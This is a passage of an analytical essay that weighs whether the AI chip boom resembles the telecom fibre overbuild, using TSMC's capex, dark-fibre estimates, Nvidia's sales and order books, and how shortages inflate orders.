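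Telecom companies worldwide had built up more than $1 trillion of debt, and their shares lost $4 trillion, according to the Columbia economist Eli Noam (2006). The effect on the wider US economy was smaller. Doms estimated that telecom companies cut their spending on information technology by $22 billion in 2001, more than two-thirds of the fall across all US businesses. That fall subtracted 0.4 percentage points from GDP growth.

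Doms also used a Federal Reserve model to test whether American businesses as a whole had bought too much technology. Falling prices explained most of the growth in spending up to 1998, but spending exceeded the model's predictions in 1999 and 2000 and then fell below them. Productivity grew faster after 1995 and faster still after 2000, which would be surprising if businesses had wasted most of the money. Doms concluded that the clearest overinvestment was in telecoms and dotcom companies.

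### Where the 97% and 99% figures come from

In an October 2025 talk with David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Baker said 97% of fibre was dark. In the May 2026 podcast, he said 99%. Both figures match estimates from TeleGeography, a telecom research firm.

The 97% figure appears to come from Dreazen's article, which cites TeleGeography's estimate that companies were using only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the US. The higher figure matches a TeleGeography estimate in Laser Focus World that 10% of strands carried traffic and 10% of the wavelength channels on those strands were lit (equipped and switched on). Multiplying the two gives 1% of potential capacity in use, so 99% was unused.

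Dreazen's wording suggests that 2.7% of the strands were in use, but the number is more likely a share of potential bandwidth. According to a later TeleGeography update, which Karnaugh copied to a South African internet forum in *How far behind are we?*, carriers had lit 3% of the maximum possible bandwidth between cities in the US and Europe. On routes into New York, they had lit 22.6 of a possible 818.2 terabits a second, or 2.8%.

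Counting strands gives a much less dramatic result. The industry association cited estimates that 25% of US backbone fibre and between 45% and 75% of fibre within cities was lit. *What bandwidth glut?* (Sistanizadeh, 2003) cites a Merrill Lynch estimate that 10% of all US fibre was in use. Light Reading's *North American carriers have lit over 40 percent of key long-haul WDM* (2003) reports a survey of more than 30 carriers that covered only fibre already fitted with WDM equipment. The carriers had lit 41.8% of the capacity of those systems.

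| What the estimate counts | Share in use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Strands, AT&T and WorldCom, end of 1996 | 53% and 69% | Kraushaar |
| Strands, US backbones, 2002 | 25% | Lightwave |
| Strands, all US fibre, about 2002 | 10% | Sistanizadeh |
| Capacity of installed WDM systems, early 2003 | 42% | Light Reading |
| Potential bandwidth, US and European intercity routes | 3% | Karnaugh |
| Potential bandwidth, all strands and channels, early 2003 | 1% | Laser Focus World |

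The estimates of potential bandwidth are the least useful for judging how much money carriers wasted. Most of the cost of a new route goes on rights of way and digging, and extra strands are cheap, so it makes sense to bury many more than anyone will need for years. Almost half of AT&T's fibre was dark in 1996, before the boom. These estimates also assume that carriers would fit every strand with the best available WDM equipment, which would have cost a great deal more.

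A GPU is more like the lit equipment, because it is expensive and its owner buys it to use immediately. The closest telecom equivalent to Baker's claim that every GPU is busy is therefore the share of installed WDM capacity that carriers had lit, which was 42%. But lit channels can also be nearly empty. An analyst at the research firm RHK estimated that traffic used only 5–15% of fully equipped backbone capacity.

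Even 15% is less alarming than it seems, because carriers have to build for peak internet traffic, which the industry association put at three to ten times the average. A network with no spare capacity at its peak would therefore be only 10–33% full on average. Carriers also normally bought new equipment when their systems were 50–70% full, so 42% was low but not extreme.

Some routes were short of capacity. A study by the consulting firm TeleChoice, done in cooperation with the big carriers and reported by eWeek, looked at 22 routes between the 12 largest US cities and found 14 at or near capacity and a glut on only four. TeleChoice predicted that customers would use up most of the available bandwidth within three years. The carriers had an interest in that conclusion, and the price collapse counts against it. Falling prices and bankruptcies are better evidence of the overbuild than any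 estimate of dark fibre, because they show that carriers could not sell capacity at a price that covered its cost.

### Who bought the networks

New owners paid a small fraction of what the networks had cost. Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million in 2003, which valued all the company's shares at about $407 million. The Indian carrier VSNL agreed in 2004 to pay $130 million for the undersea network of the American conglomerate Tyco, about 96% less than the roughly $3 billion it had cost to build.

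Level 3 survived the crash, though its shares lost more than 95% of their value. In 2002 a group led by Warren Buffett put $500 million into the company to help it buy weaker rivals, and it went on to buy Genuity, WilTel and Broadwing. In 2011 it paid about $3 billion, including debt, for Global Crossing, so investors who bought into Global Crossing after its bankruptcy did far better than the original ones. Internet companies also wanted cheap fibre, and in 2005 Google was recruiting people to negotiate for it.

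Dreazen warned in 2002 that carriers coming out of bankruptcy free of debt might undercut their rivals and cause another round of failures.

Demand took two years to catch up in some parts of the market and more than a decade in others. In 2001, Coffman and Odlyzko expected supply and demand to roughly balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling. Merrill Lynch expected carriers to need more equipment by the end of 2003, then moved its forecast for a recovery in equipment sales to early 2004. Noam found that the industry stabilised in 2004.

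Carriers needed much longer to use up the potential bandwidth. According to Cablefax, TeleGeography found that capacity requirements to the US and Europe grew by more than 50% a year from 2002, and that nearly 90% of the US operators it surveyed planned to light more wavelengths in 2010. At 50% annual growth, a network that had lit 3% of its potential bandwidth in 2002 would have filled it in about 2011, and one that had lit 1% in about 2013 or 2014.

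Technology kept raising that limit, so some of the fibre may never have been needed. Carriers had often buried four conduits (pipes for cable) and filled only one. When better fibre came on the market, at least some of them ran it through the empty conduits and left the old strands dark. For those carriers, the trench was the most valuable thing left from the boom, and it had also been the most expensive part to build.

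## What TSMC's capacity decisions reveal

Telecom carriers could lay as much fibre as their lenders would fund, but AI companies depend on TSMC, which decides how much capacity to build for the most advanced wafers. TSMC cut its capex in 2023 and again in 2024, while the hyperscalers raced to build data centres, and has roughly doubled it since. Baker would watch these decisions above anything else to tell whether there is a bubble.

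### Why a foundry is cautious

A foundry spends most of its money before it sells any wafers. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and its owner writes it off over five years, at $4 billion a year. When full, it sells $8 billion of wafers a year and spends $1 billion on materials, power and other inputs, so the owner makes $3 billion. If orders halve, revenue drops to $4 billion and input costs to $0.5 billion, but depreciation is still $4 billion, so the owner loses $0.5 billion. If the owner could cut all its costs in line with orders, it would still make $1.5 billion.

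Empty fabs also push down prices. The owner has already paid for the fab, so it gains from any order that brings in more than the cost of the inputs, which is an eighth of the normal price in this example. Two foundries with idle fabs can undercut each other a long way before either prefers to turn work down. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (January 2026), Ben Thompson similarly argues that nearly all of a foundry's costs are capex, so too much capacity could turn TSMC's large margins into losses and weaken its prices for years.

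TSMC also has to forecast demand years ahead. Its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in January that a new fab takes two to three years to build. The 2026 budget would therefore add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, with most of the new supply coming in 2028 and 2029, according to the transcript of TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In April he added that raising production to full volume takes another two to three years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). A fab that TSMC approves in December 2026 may not reach full output until 2031 or 2032.

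When an analyst asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei said, "I'm also very nervous about it." TSMC was about to spend $52–56 billion in a year, and he said spending it carelessly would be a big disaster for the company.

TSMC has some ways to limit the damage from a bad forecast. It can convert tools from its 5-nanometre manufacturing process to the newer 3-nanometre one. It can also put up a building and delay the tools, which are more expensive than the building.

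This flexibility also helps when demand is higher than expected. In January TSMC forecast that its 2026 revenue would grow by close to 30%, and by October it expected 44%, a difference of about $17 billion. None of the extra revenue could have come from fabs it started in 2026. Part of it probably came from higher prices, but TSMC also got more wafers out of its existing fabs.

### TSMC's capex since 2020

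The table gives TSMC's capex and revenue in US dollars. The 2026 row uses the company's guidance, with percentages calculated from the midpoint of the capex range.

| Year | Capex | Change in capex | Revenue | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $17.2bn | – | $45.5bn | 38% |
| 2021 | $30.0bn | +74% | $56.8bn | 53% |
| 2022 | $36.3bn | +21% | $75.9bn | 48% |
| 2023 | $30.4bn | –16% | $69.3bn | 44% |
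| 2024 | $29.8bn | –2% | $90.1bn | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9bn | +37% | $122bn | 33% |
| 2026 (guidance) | $60–64bn | +52% | about $176bn | 35% |

Thompson attributes the 2021 jump to pandemic chip shortages and a belief in 5G phones. When phone and computer makers cut their orders, TSMC's revenue fell by 9% in 2023 and it reduced capex for two years. Hyperscalers were sharply increasing their own capex after ChatGPT's release, and Thompson concludes that TSMC did not believe the hype. He blames TSMC's capex cuts for the present shortage, since fabs started in 2023 and 2024 could have supplied chips in 2026.

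The cuts may be weaker evidence of TSMC's view of AI than Thompson suggests. A foundry with idle capacity has little reason to build more, whatever it thinks of the next technology. TSMC had built too much capacity for phones, which may partly explain cuts that look like good judgement about AI.

TSMC is spending a much smaller share of its revenue on capex in 2026 than it did in 2021. However, that revenue depends on the same boom as the capex. If sales fell back to their 2025 level, the $62 billion of capex would be 51% of revenue, almost the same share as in 2021.

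TSMC raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion in July. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said rising demand was the most important reason and higher tool prices were another. Each new process also costs more for the same number of wafers. If the cost per unit of capacity rose 15% in a year, a 52% larger budget would buy only 32% more capacity.

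The company won't give a figure for 2027. It says only that its capex for 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than the $101 billion it spent from 2023 to 2025. Analysts have filled in the numbers:

- 金融界's *花旗预计台积电到2027年营收增幅或保持四成以上，明年AI相关营收增长或接近翻倍* (2026) reports Citi's forecast of $81 billion in 2027 and $90 billion in 2028.
- In October Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion for 2027 and UBS $90 billion, while the average in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*.
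- Bank of America raised its 2027 forecast from $78 billion in August to $83 billion in November.

The midpoint of TSMC's 2026 capex guidance and Citi's forecasts for the following two years add up to $233 billion, 2.3 times the total for the previous three years. Citi expects TSMC's revenue to keep growing by more than 40% a year through 2027. At exactly 40%, 2027 revenue would be about $247 billion, and capex would be 33% of it. If revenue grew by only 10% that year, the same capex would be 42% of revenue.

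Bank of America bases its forecast partly on the spending that TSMC's board approves, because the company can't order tools until the board releases the money. By August, approvals for the first three quarters of 2026 were 99% higher than a year earlier, as 謝 (2026) reports in *台積電 2027 年資本支出可能上看 850 億美元，美銀維持買進、目標價 3,100 元*. The board approved another $41 billion in November, bringing the year's total to 116% above the previous year's. Advanced wafer production accounted for 56% of that sum, the highest share since 2022, according to 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速* (2026).

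The share of spending on buildings and cleanrooms also fell, from an average of 47% in 2024 and 2025 to 35% in the year to August 2026. Bank of America reads the shift towards tools as a sign that new capacity is close to opening. Buying tools is also a firmer commitment, because a full set of idle machines costs its owner far more than an empty building.

### How TSMC checks its customers' forecasts

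Wei told analysts in July that he believes what each customer tells him about demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If three chip designers compete for a market of 2 million chips and each sincerely expects to win half, each orders a million and the foundry receives orders for 3 million. TSMC therefore compares the sum of its customers' forecasts with its own estimate of the whole market.

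TSMC also talks to its customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies that buy chips from designers such as Nvidia. Wei spent three or four months on this before setting the January budget. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and one said AI was bringing more users to its social media. He checked their finances and found them "very rich". When he asked about electricity, one replied that it had planned its power supply five or six years earlier and that the bottleneck was TSMC's silicon. Wei also looked into the suppliers of turbines, server racks and cooling systems.

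By July TSMC was tracking the construction of individual data centres, including their location and racks, to make sure customers would not put its chips into storage. In October Wei said the company had sent its own teams to inspect building progress and power supply in the United States. TSMC also reviews the cloud companies' capex and finances, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). After these checks it still estimated that demand exceeded supply, and it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

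Unlike Lucent in the telecom boom, TSMC doesn't finance or invest in its customers or their customers, Wei said in July. It also pays for its fabs from its own operating cash flow, which was NT$2.3 trillion in 2025 against capex of NT$1.3 trillion.

Wei's checks leave much of the overbuild risk untested. The cloud companies want more chips, so they have a reason to reassure him. The one that told him to ignore every problem except silicon was also asking him to make more chips. Site visits can show that a customer will install the chips, but not that the chips will earn back their cost. An inspector touring the American telecom industry in 1999, when it was overbuilding, would have found crews burying fibre on schedule. Evidence that AI raises a hyperscaler's profits is more relevant, but what Wei saw came from the hyperscalers themselves. Their wealth also lets them overspend for longer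 than poorer customers could.

TSMC's pricing makes the shortage look larger. The company describes its prices as "strategic, not opportunistic", and Wei joked in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much but his customers could not survive it. Memory makers have been less restrained, and he said he was jealous of one company's 86% gross margin; TSMC's was 67.7%. If TSMC charged more, its customers would order fewer wafers and the shortage would narrow, though perhaps not by much, because wafers are a small part of the cost of a complete AI system, as Thompson points out.

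### Two views of the same shortage

Baker and Thompson agree that TSMC has limited the supply of AI chips, but disagree about whether to be grateful for it. Baker thinks investors should thank TSMC if the boom ends without a bubble. He worked at the fund manager Fidelity during the dotcom boom and recalls a colleague, George Vanderheiden, who refused to buy internet shares, lost his clients' confidence and retired in early 2000, shortly before those shares crashed.

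Thompson calls TSMC a brake on the build-out. He quotes executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, who all told investors in late 2025 that they could use or sell more computing than they had. In his view, TSMC's caution has already cost them revenue, and the loss could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of the decade. That caution protects TSMC from the risk of an empty fab but leaves the hyperscalers at risk of having too little computing to sell.

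TSMC wants less capacity than its customers do, and the inventory formula, which weighs the cost of a shortage against the cost of idle capacity, shows why. Suppose each unit of shortage costs TSMC half as much as a unit of idle capacity, because its customers have no other supplier and will wait. TSMC should then build enough to meet all demand a third of the time. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 300 and 900 units, it should build 500.

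If customers could leave for Samsung, so that a shortage cost TSMC twice as much as idle capacity, TSMC should build 700 units, enough to meet demand two-thirds of the time. Samsung's fabs would add to that. Thompson reaches the same conclusion without the formula. He thinks hyperscalers will not get more wafers by begging, and that only competition between foundries would make TSMC take more risk. He also thinks only such competition could produce a true AI bubble, which he would partly welcome because of what bubbles leave behind. He wants the hyperscalers and chip designers to help turn Intel and Samsung into viable alternatives, while Baker hopes that neither will become one on a large scale.

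Thompson's estimate of the damage depends on how customers respond to prices, because a chip shortage also raises rents on existing chips. If capacity is 10% lower and the price elasticity of demand is 2, rents rise by about 5% and industry revenue falls by about 5%. If the elasticity is 0.5, rents rise by 23% and revenue rises by 11%. In that case, the hyperscalers as a group make more money because of TSMC's caution, although one that gets fewer chips than its rivals can still lose.

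Baker's argument has a weakness too, because computing can grow much faster than the number of wafers. Wei said in January that performance had almost doubled or tripled with each generation of Nvidia's chips. If TSMC supplies 30% more wafers and the chips on each one do twice as much work, customers get 2.6 times as much new computing. WDM had a similar effect on fibre. Customers may well want all of that computing, but if they don't, TSMC's limit on wafers would not prevent an overbuild.

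### Intel, Samsung and Terafab

Baker's test sets a rough limit of 30% on the market share of Intel or Samsung but gives no figure for TSMC's expansion, so applying that part of the test takes some judgement.

TSMC is expanding faster than before. According to 张's summary of the October results call, nearly 25 projects are under way. In the transcript in the same article, Wei describes nearly 20 fabs under construction and a programme of 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it has dropped that practice for the 3-nanometre process. It announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, to open in the first half of 2028, on top of three already planned in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. It also expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027.

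In July, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion, to build at least four more fabs. Wei would not give a schedule, saying it depended on the market. The figure is therefore a statement of intent, unlike the board's approvals, which release money. In October he confirmed that TSMC had sent a team to study sites in Texas, though it has not decided to build there. ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026) covers the same plans.

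Wei also said in October that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others and wanted every opportunity it could get. Thompson expected TSMC to behave this way once it had to worry about rivals, though he wrote in January that it was pressing the brake harder than ever. His comparison used the original budget, which implied a 32% rise in capex in 2026, whereas the current budget implies 52%.

Wafers are still scarce, so Baker's condition holds for now. But the shortage reflects how much capacity TSMC built in earlier years. The fabs it is starting now will begin to open in about 2028, and nobody yet knows whether customers will buy their output at a price that covers its cost.

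Samsung and Intel both have the means to compete. In July Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, pointed out that Samsung was making huge profits from memory, that Intel had the support of the US government and that several American companies were talking to them. He had also brought up Intel in January, after President Trump mentioned Nvidia and Apple as possible partners. Wei replied that a chip designer needs two or three years to learn a new foundry's process and design a product for it, and another one or two to reach large volumes.

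By that timetable, a company that chose Intel in December 2026 would receive large numbers of chips between the end of 2029 and 2031. Market share is therefore a very late warning. Samsung or Intel would have to order tools years before reaching 30% of the market, which would give TSMC time to respond with its own fabs. Machine orders should reveal a break in discipline sooner. ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that foundries need for the most advanced chips, and Chan noted in July that ASML had just announced plans to increase production of them for 2028.

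Some of the business going to Intel is for advanced packaging, which AI chips need to join processors and memory closely together in one unit. Wei said in July that TSMC's own packaging capacity is so tight that it is limiting its customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's version, EMIB-T, because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. An AI company that goes to Intel only for packaging adds to the supply of finished chips without giving TSMC a rival in making wafers.

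It is less clear how Terafab, Musk's planned chip factory, fits in. Baker expects it to succeed because its partnership with Intel gives it access to decades of experience and he thinks the toolmakers will send their best engineers. He puts Intel three to five quarters behind the leaders. In October TSMC confirmed that it was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜？* (黃, 2026) reports that Wei was open to various forms of cooperation but insisted that TSMC must run the fab. Musk had said that his own companies would build and run it and that TSMC might rent part. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources saw TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly on the October call.

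A deal between TSMC and Musk could weaken TSMC's restraint in adding capacity even if TSMC ran the fab. If Musk's companies owned the building and machines, they would bear much of the loss from an empty fab, so TSMC would risk less by expanding there. Musk also wants chips for his own companies, so he may judge the right amount of capacity differently from a foundry that has to fill its fabs with other companies' orders. If the talks fail and he builds with Intel instead, TSMC will have no say over the extra supply.

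### How reliable the signal is

TSMC may raise its capex because its customers have proved their demand or because its managers have come to share their optimism, and the budget looks the same in both cases. Wendell Huang, the finance chief, tells analysts that higher capex at TSMC always goes with higher growth opportunities in the following years. But since 2020 revenue has fallen only in 2023, straight after the two years of heaviest spending relative to sales, and it grew fastest in 2025 and 2026, after two years of capex cuts. Huang's claim looks better once the time needed to build a fab is taken into account, because the money TSMC spent in 2021 and 2022 helped supply the chips it sold in 2024 and 2025. One cycle is too little evidence to show whether he is right.

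TSMC's managers have also been confident before. In 2021 they planned to spend $100 billion over three years to support what they called structural growth in demand, a phrase they still use. They expected to spend $40–44 billion in 2022 but cut the budget to about $36 billion when phone and computer makers reduced their orders. TSMC's gross margin fell from 59.6% in 2022 to 54.4% in 2023. The misjudgement was expensive, but TSMC as a whole had not overbuilt, because it still sold its wafers for far more than they cost. It then underestimated demand for AI chips. Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, said in January that TSMC had been short of capacity for AI customers since 2024.

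A mistake like the one in 2021 would hurt TSMC more now. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, provided 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 58% in 2025. Phones provided 21%, so TSMC has less other revenue to offset a fall in AI orders. As 謝 points out, money TSMC spends today becomes depreciation about two years later. Bank of America expects depreciation to grow by about 20% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would leave it 44% higher in 2028 than in 2026, whether or not the orders arrive. The bank still expects TSMC to keep its gross margin above 60%.

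Wafers also have to be the scarcest input for TSMC's wafer decisions to determine how many GPUs get built. Suppose TSMC makes enough wafers for 10 million GPUs, but there is only enough memory for 9 million and enough packaging for 8 million. Customers would get 8 million GPUs even if TSMC made 25% more wafers. Packaging capacity would be limiting an overbuild, and TSMC's restraint on wafers would make no difference. Wei said in July that packaging was already limiting customers and that TSMC had to move money to whichever tools were short, most recently machines for testing chips. Analysts on the October call also asked about electricity, high-bandwidth memory and lasers for networking.

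Shortages like these can make TSMC's capacity decisions a misleading signal in both directions. If electricity runs short, customers may delay buying chips that TSMC has built fabs to make, and a fall in its capex would then reflect the power shortage rather than weak demand for AI. If several bottlenecks ease at once, the supply of computing could jump without any change in TSMC's plans.

Analysts went from wondering whether TSMC's spending was safe to worrying that it was too low. In January, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked about fears of a bubble and what made Wei confident enough to commit so much money. In July, after the budget had risen, he asked whether a long shortage was really in TSMC's interest. Sunny Lin of UBS said it was essential for TSMC to show more determination to expand. These remarks don't show what investors did with their money.

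By October doubts had returned. Asian chip shares fell sharply on the day TSMC reported its third-quarter results, amid worries about interest rates and whether AI companies could keep paying for their data centres. The analyst Laura Chen asked how TSMC would reduce the risk of the supply chain building too much. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company raised its revenue forecast that day but kept its capex budget unchanged. That may not be a sign of caution, because TSMC had little time to spend more with eleven weeks of the year left.

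Asked in January whether the chip industry could have three, four or five good years in a row, Wei said, "I do not know." In July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but could not rule out a dip along the way. TSMC could withstand a dip because it held $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, but a neocloud that had borrowed to buy chips might not.

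## What chip sales forecasts and order books reveal

TSMC's capacity decisions limit how many AI chips anyone can buy but are a poor guide to demand, so investors look to Nvidia. Its quarterly results show what customers have bought, and its order figures and forecasts suggest what they will buy next. Orders are weaker evidence than sales, because buyers who fear a shortage often order more than they need.

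### From wafers to revenue

Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which it began selling in 2026, each join two dies, the pieces of silicon that TSMC cuts from a wafer. Each die is close to 26 by 33 millimetres, the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. About 60 dies of that size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, after allowing for waste at the round edge. If 70% of them work, a wafer supplies 42 good dies, enough for 21 GPUs. The 70% is an assumption, since TSMC and Nvidia keep their yields secret.

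In October 2025, Huang said Nvidia had $500 billion of orders for 20 million GPUs from the Blackwell generation and its successor, Rubin. He counted each die as a GPU, so a two-die GPU averaged roughly $50,000, including networking equipment. At that price, an allocation of 10,000 wafers a month, enough for 210,000 two-die GPUs, would bring in about $10.5 billion of monthly revenue.

That estimate is probably too high. In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that TSMC could make about 700,000 Rubin GPUs, or 6.4 per wafer, with a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometre wafers that phone companies were due to use in 2026. Their figure per wafer may be lower partly because a Rubin system also needs processors and networking chips made on the same process. Yields may also be lower than 70%.

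| | 21 GPUs per wafer | 6.4 GPUs per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs from 10,000 wafers | 210,000 | 64,000 |
| Revenue at $50,000 each | $10.5bn | $3.2bn |
| Wafers a month needed for Nvidia's latest data-centre revenue | 34,000 | 112,000 |

Either way, Nvidia can raise its revenue only by getting more wafers, making more GPUs from each one or charging more per GPU.

TSMC can increase the supply of wafers for AI faster than its total output by taking wafers from other products. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That shift alone would raise the supply for AI by about 45%, but it could not be repeated, because only 14% of the wafers would be left for phones and PCs.

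### Nvidia's results and forecasts

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres provided $107.6 billion of it. The table shows that revenue has grown steadily.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0bn | +22% |
| January 2026 | $68.1bn | +20% |
| April 2026 | $81.6bn | +20% |
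| July 2026 | $96.2bn | +18% |
| October 2026 | $115.8bn | +20% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130bn, plus or minus 3% | +12% |

Analysts had expected Nvidia's revenue to be $109 billion in the latest quarter and $125 billion in the next (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). The company's new forecast is less impressive than it looks because the next quarter has an extra week (secwatch.observer, 2026, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*), and revenue per week would rise by only 4%. The forecast also assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China.

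Nvidia is much more optimistic about the following year. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, raised the company's forecast of revenue growth for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). If Nvidia meets its forecast for the current quarter, it will take in about $424 billion this fiscal year, so 75% growth would mean about $740 billion the next year. To reach that, revenue would have to grow by about 18% a quarter all year, after adjusting for the extra week, which is close to the pace of the past year.

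Huang's order figures have so far proved too low. The $500 billion he announced in October 2025 covered Blackwell and Rubin from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026. Nvidia's total revenue will be about $640 billion over the two fiscal years that roughly match those dates, and about nine-tenths of it comes from data centres. Even after subtracting older chips, data-centre revenue is well over $500 billion. In March 2026 Huang raised the figure to at least $1 trillion through 2027. Nvidia's latest forecasts imply about $1.25 trillion.

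This record doesn't show that Nvidia is good at predicting demand, because when customers will take every chip, a sales forecast is a forecast of supply. Nvidia can make that forecast by asking TSMC and the memory makers what they will deliver. Its forecasts will test its ability to predict demand only when it has chips left over.

Nvidia's accounts are also under investigation. On 4 December the company told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that weaknesses in its financial controls would delay its formal report on the October quarter, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* that investors should no longer rely on the auditor PwC's earlier opinion of those controls.

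Nvidia has withdrawn its conclusions about its controls, but not its revenue figures. The weaknesses in those controls concern hotline complaints that were not escalated and senior managers who did not disclose relationships. Nvidia is also re-examining some shipments in Taiwan and how it accounted for them, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). The SEC is separately examining Nvidia's accounting.

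### Baker's $2 trillion estimate

Baker estimated that Nvidia could sell $2 trillion of GPUs in 2026 or 2027, which is 4.3 times Nvidia's current annual rate of revenue and 2.7 times its own forecast for the next fiscal year. He was estimating demand rather than predicting sales, since TSMC could not have opened enough new fabs by 2027 even if it had agreed in May 2026 to build them.

When GPUs are scarce, nobody can observe the full demand for them. Baker applied the same reasoning to Anthropic in The Transcript Desk interview. He put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion and thought it might be $100 billion, $150 billion or even $200 billion if the company had all the computing it wanted.

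If IT equipment is 68% of the cost, as in Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, data centres holding $2 trillion of GPUs would cost at least $2.9 trillion in total. That is four times what the four hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026. At $8.2 billion for each 200 megawatts, those data centres would need about 72 gigawatts of power, more than the combined capacity of all data centres in the United States at the start of the year. Customers may want that many GPUs, but they could not pay for them or power them within a year.

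Nvidia's prices are another clue to the size of unmet demand. If customers would buy 4.3 times as many GPUs at today's price, then with a price elasticity of 2, Nvidia could roughly double its price and still sell every GPU it has. With an elasticity of 1, it could charge 4.3 times as much. Nvidia has not raised prices nearly that much. It may be holding back to keep its customers' goodwill, as TSMC does, or unmet demand may be much smaller than Baker thinks.

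In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every neocloud they knew for a small group of GPUs and found that customers had already reserved them all. Rental prices were rising even for chips almost two generations old. This is good evidence that demand exceeded supply at the time, but it doesn't show by how much.

### How shortages inflate orders

If customers need 100 GPUs and the supplier has 80 to share out in proportion to orders, a customer that wants all the GPUs it needs has a reason to order 25% more. If every customer does so, orders rise to 125, each customer still gets 80% of what it needs, and the supplier can fill only 64% of orders. Customers then have a reason to inflate their next orders even more. In 1997, Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described this behaviour as one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely at each step away from the final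 customer.

Several cloud companies can also order chips for the same customer. An AI lab that wants 100,000 GPUs may negotiate with three cloud companies. If each orders enough chips for the whole deal, Nvidia receives orders for 300,000, and two of the companies will have no customer for theirs.

Orders can swing even when nobody exaggerates demand. Suppose a server maker and its chip supplier each keep ten weeks of stock, and customers start buying 110 servers a week instead of 100. Each company raises its stock to match the higher rate over the next ten weeks.

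| Weekly orders | Before | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers to server maker | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Server maker to chip supplier | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Chip supplier to foundry | 100 | 140 | 100 |

The foundry's orders jump 40% and then fall 29%, although customers never bought fewer servers. If the foundry builds a fab based on the first ten weeks of orders, the fab will open long after the jump has ended.

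Long waiting times also inflate order books. A buyer that uses 100 chips a week and waits 13 weeks for delivery needs 1,300 on order. If the wait doubles, the buyer needs 2,600. The extra 1,300 look like new demand, but they drop out of the order book once deliveries speed up.

### Cisco and the chip cycle of 2021–2023

Cisco sold much of the network equipment that carriers and dotcom companies bought in the telecom boom. In 2000 a shortage of components meant long waits for its customers, so some ordered the same equipment from both Cisco and its rivals. To catch up with orders, Cisco built up its inventory and promised to buy large quantities of parts from its suppliers.

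Cisco's revenue fell by 30%, from $6.75 billion in the quarter ending in January 2001 to $4.73 billion in the next quarter. The company wrote off $2.25 billion of inventory, almost half of that quarter's revenue. Internet traffic was still growing fast, but many customers were running out of money and others already had more equipment than they could use.

The chip industry repeated the pattern during the pandemic. Car makers cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020, then found that foundries had given their production slots to makers of phones and computers. Typical delivery times roughly doubled to about six months, and companies that had run out of chips began to stockpile them. When people bought fewer computers and phones, those companies used up their stocks before ordering again. Worldwide chip sales fell from $574 billion in 2022 to $527 billion in 2023.

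Nvidia also misjudged the 2022 chip cycle. In May of that year it forecast revenue of $8.1 billion for the following quarter. Sales of graphics cards for gaming collapsed, revenue came to $6.7 billion, and the company took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for chips it had made or agreed to buy. Early the next year, Micron wrote down its inventory of memory chips by $1.4 billion. Nvidia could miss its forecast by so much because it had plenty of chips and too few customers, the reverse of its position in 2026.

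### Signs of over-ordering in 2026

Phone makers' chip orders ran ahead of sales this year. According to Chiam and colleagues, Apple and other buyers of smartphone chips had placed orders that assumed slight growth in 2026. By March, rising memory prices were making phones more expensive, and sales looked likely to fall by more than 10%. The mistake left little idle capacity because AI companies wanted any wafers that phone makers gave up. If AI companies cut their own orders, no similar group of buyers is waiting to take the wafers.

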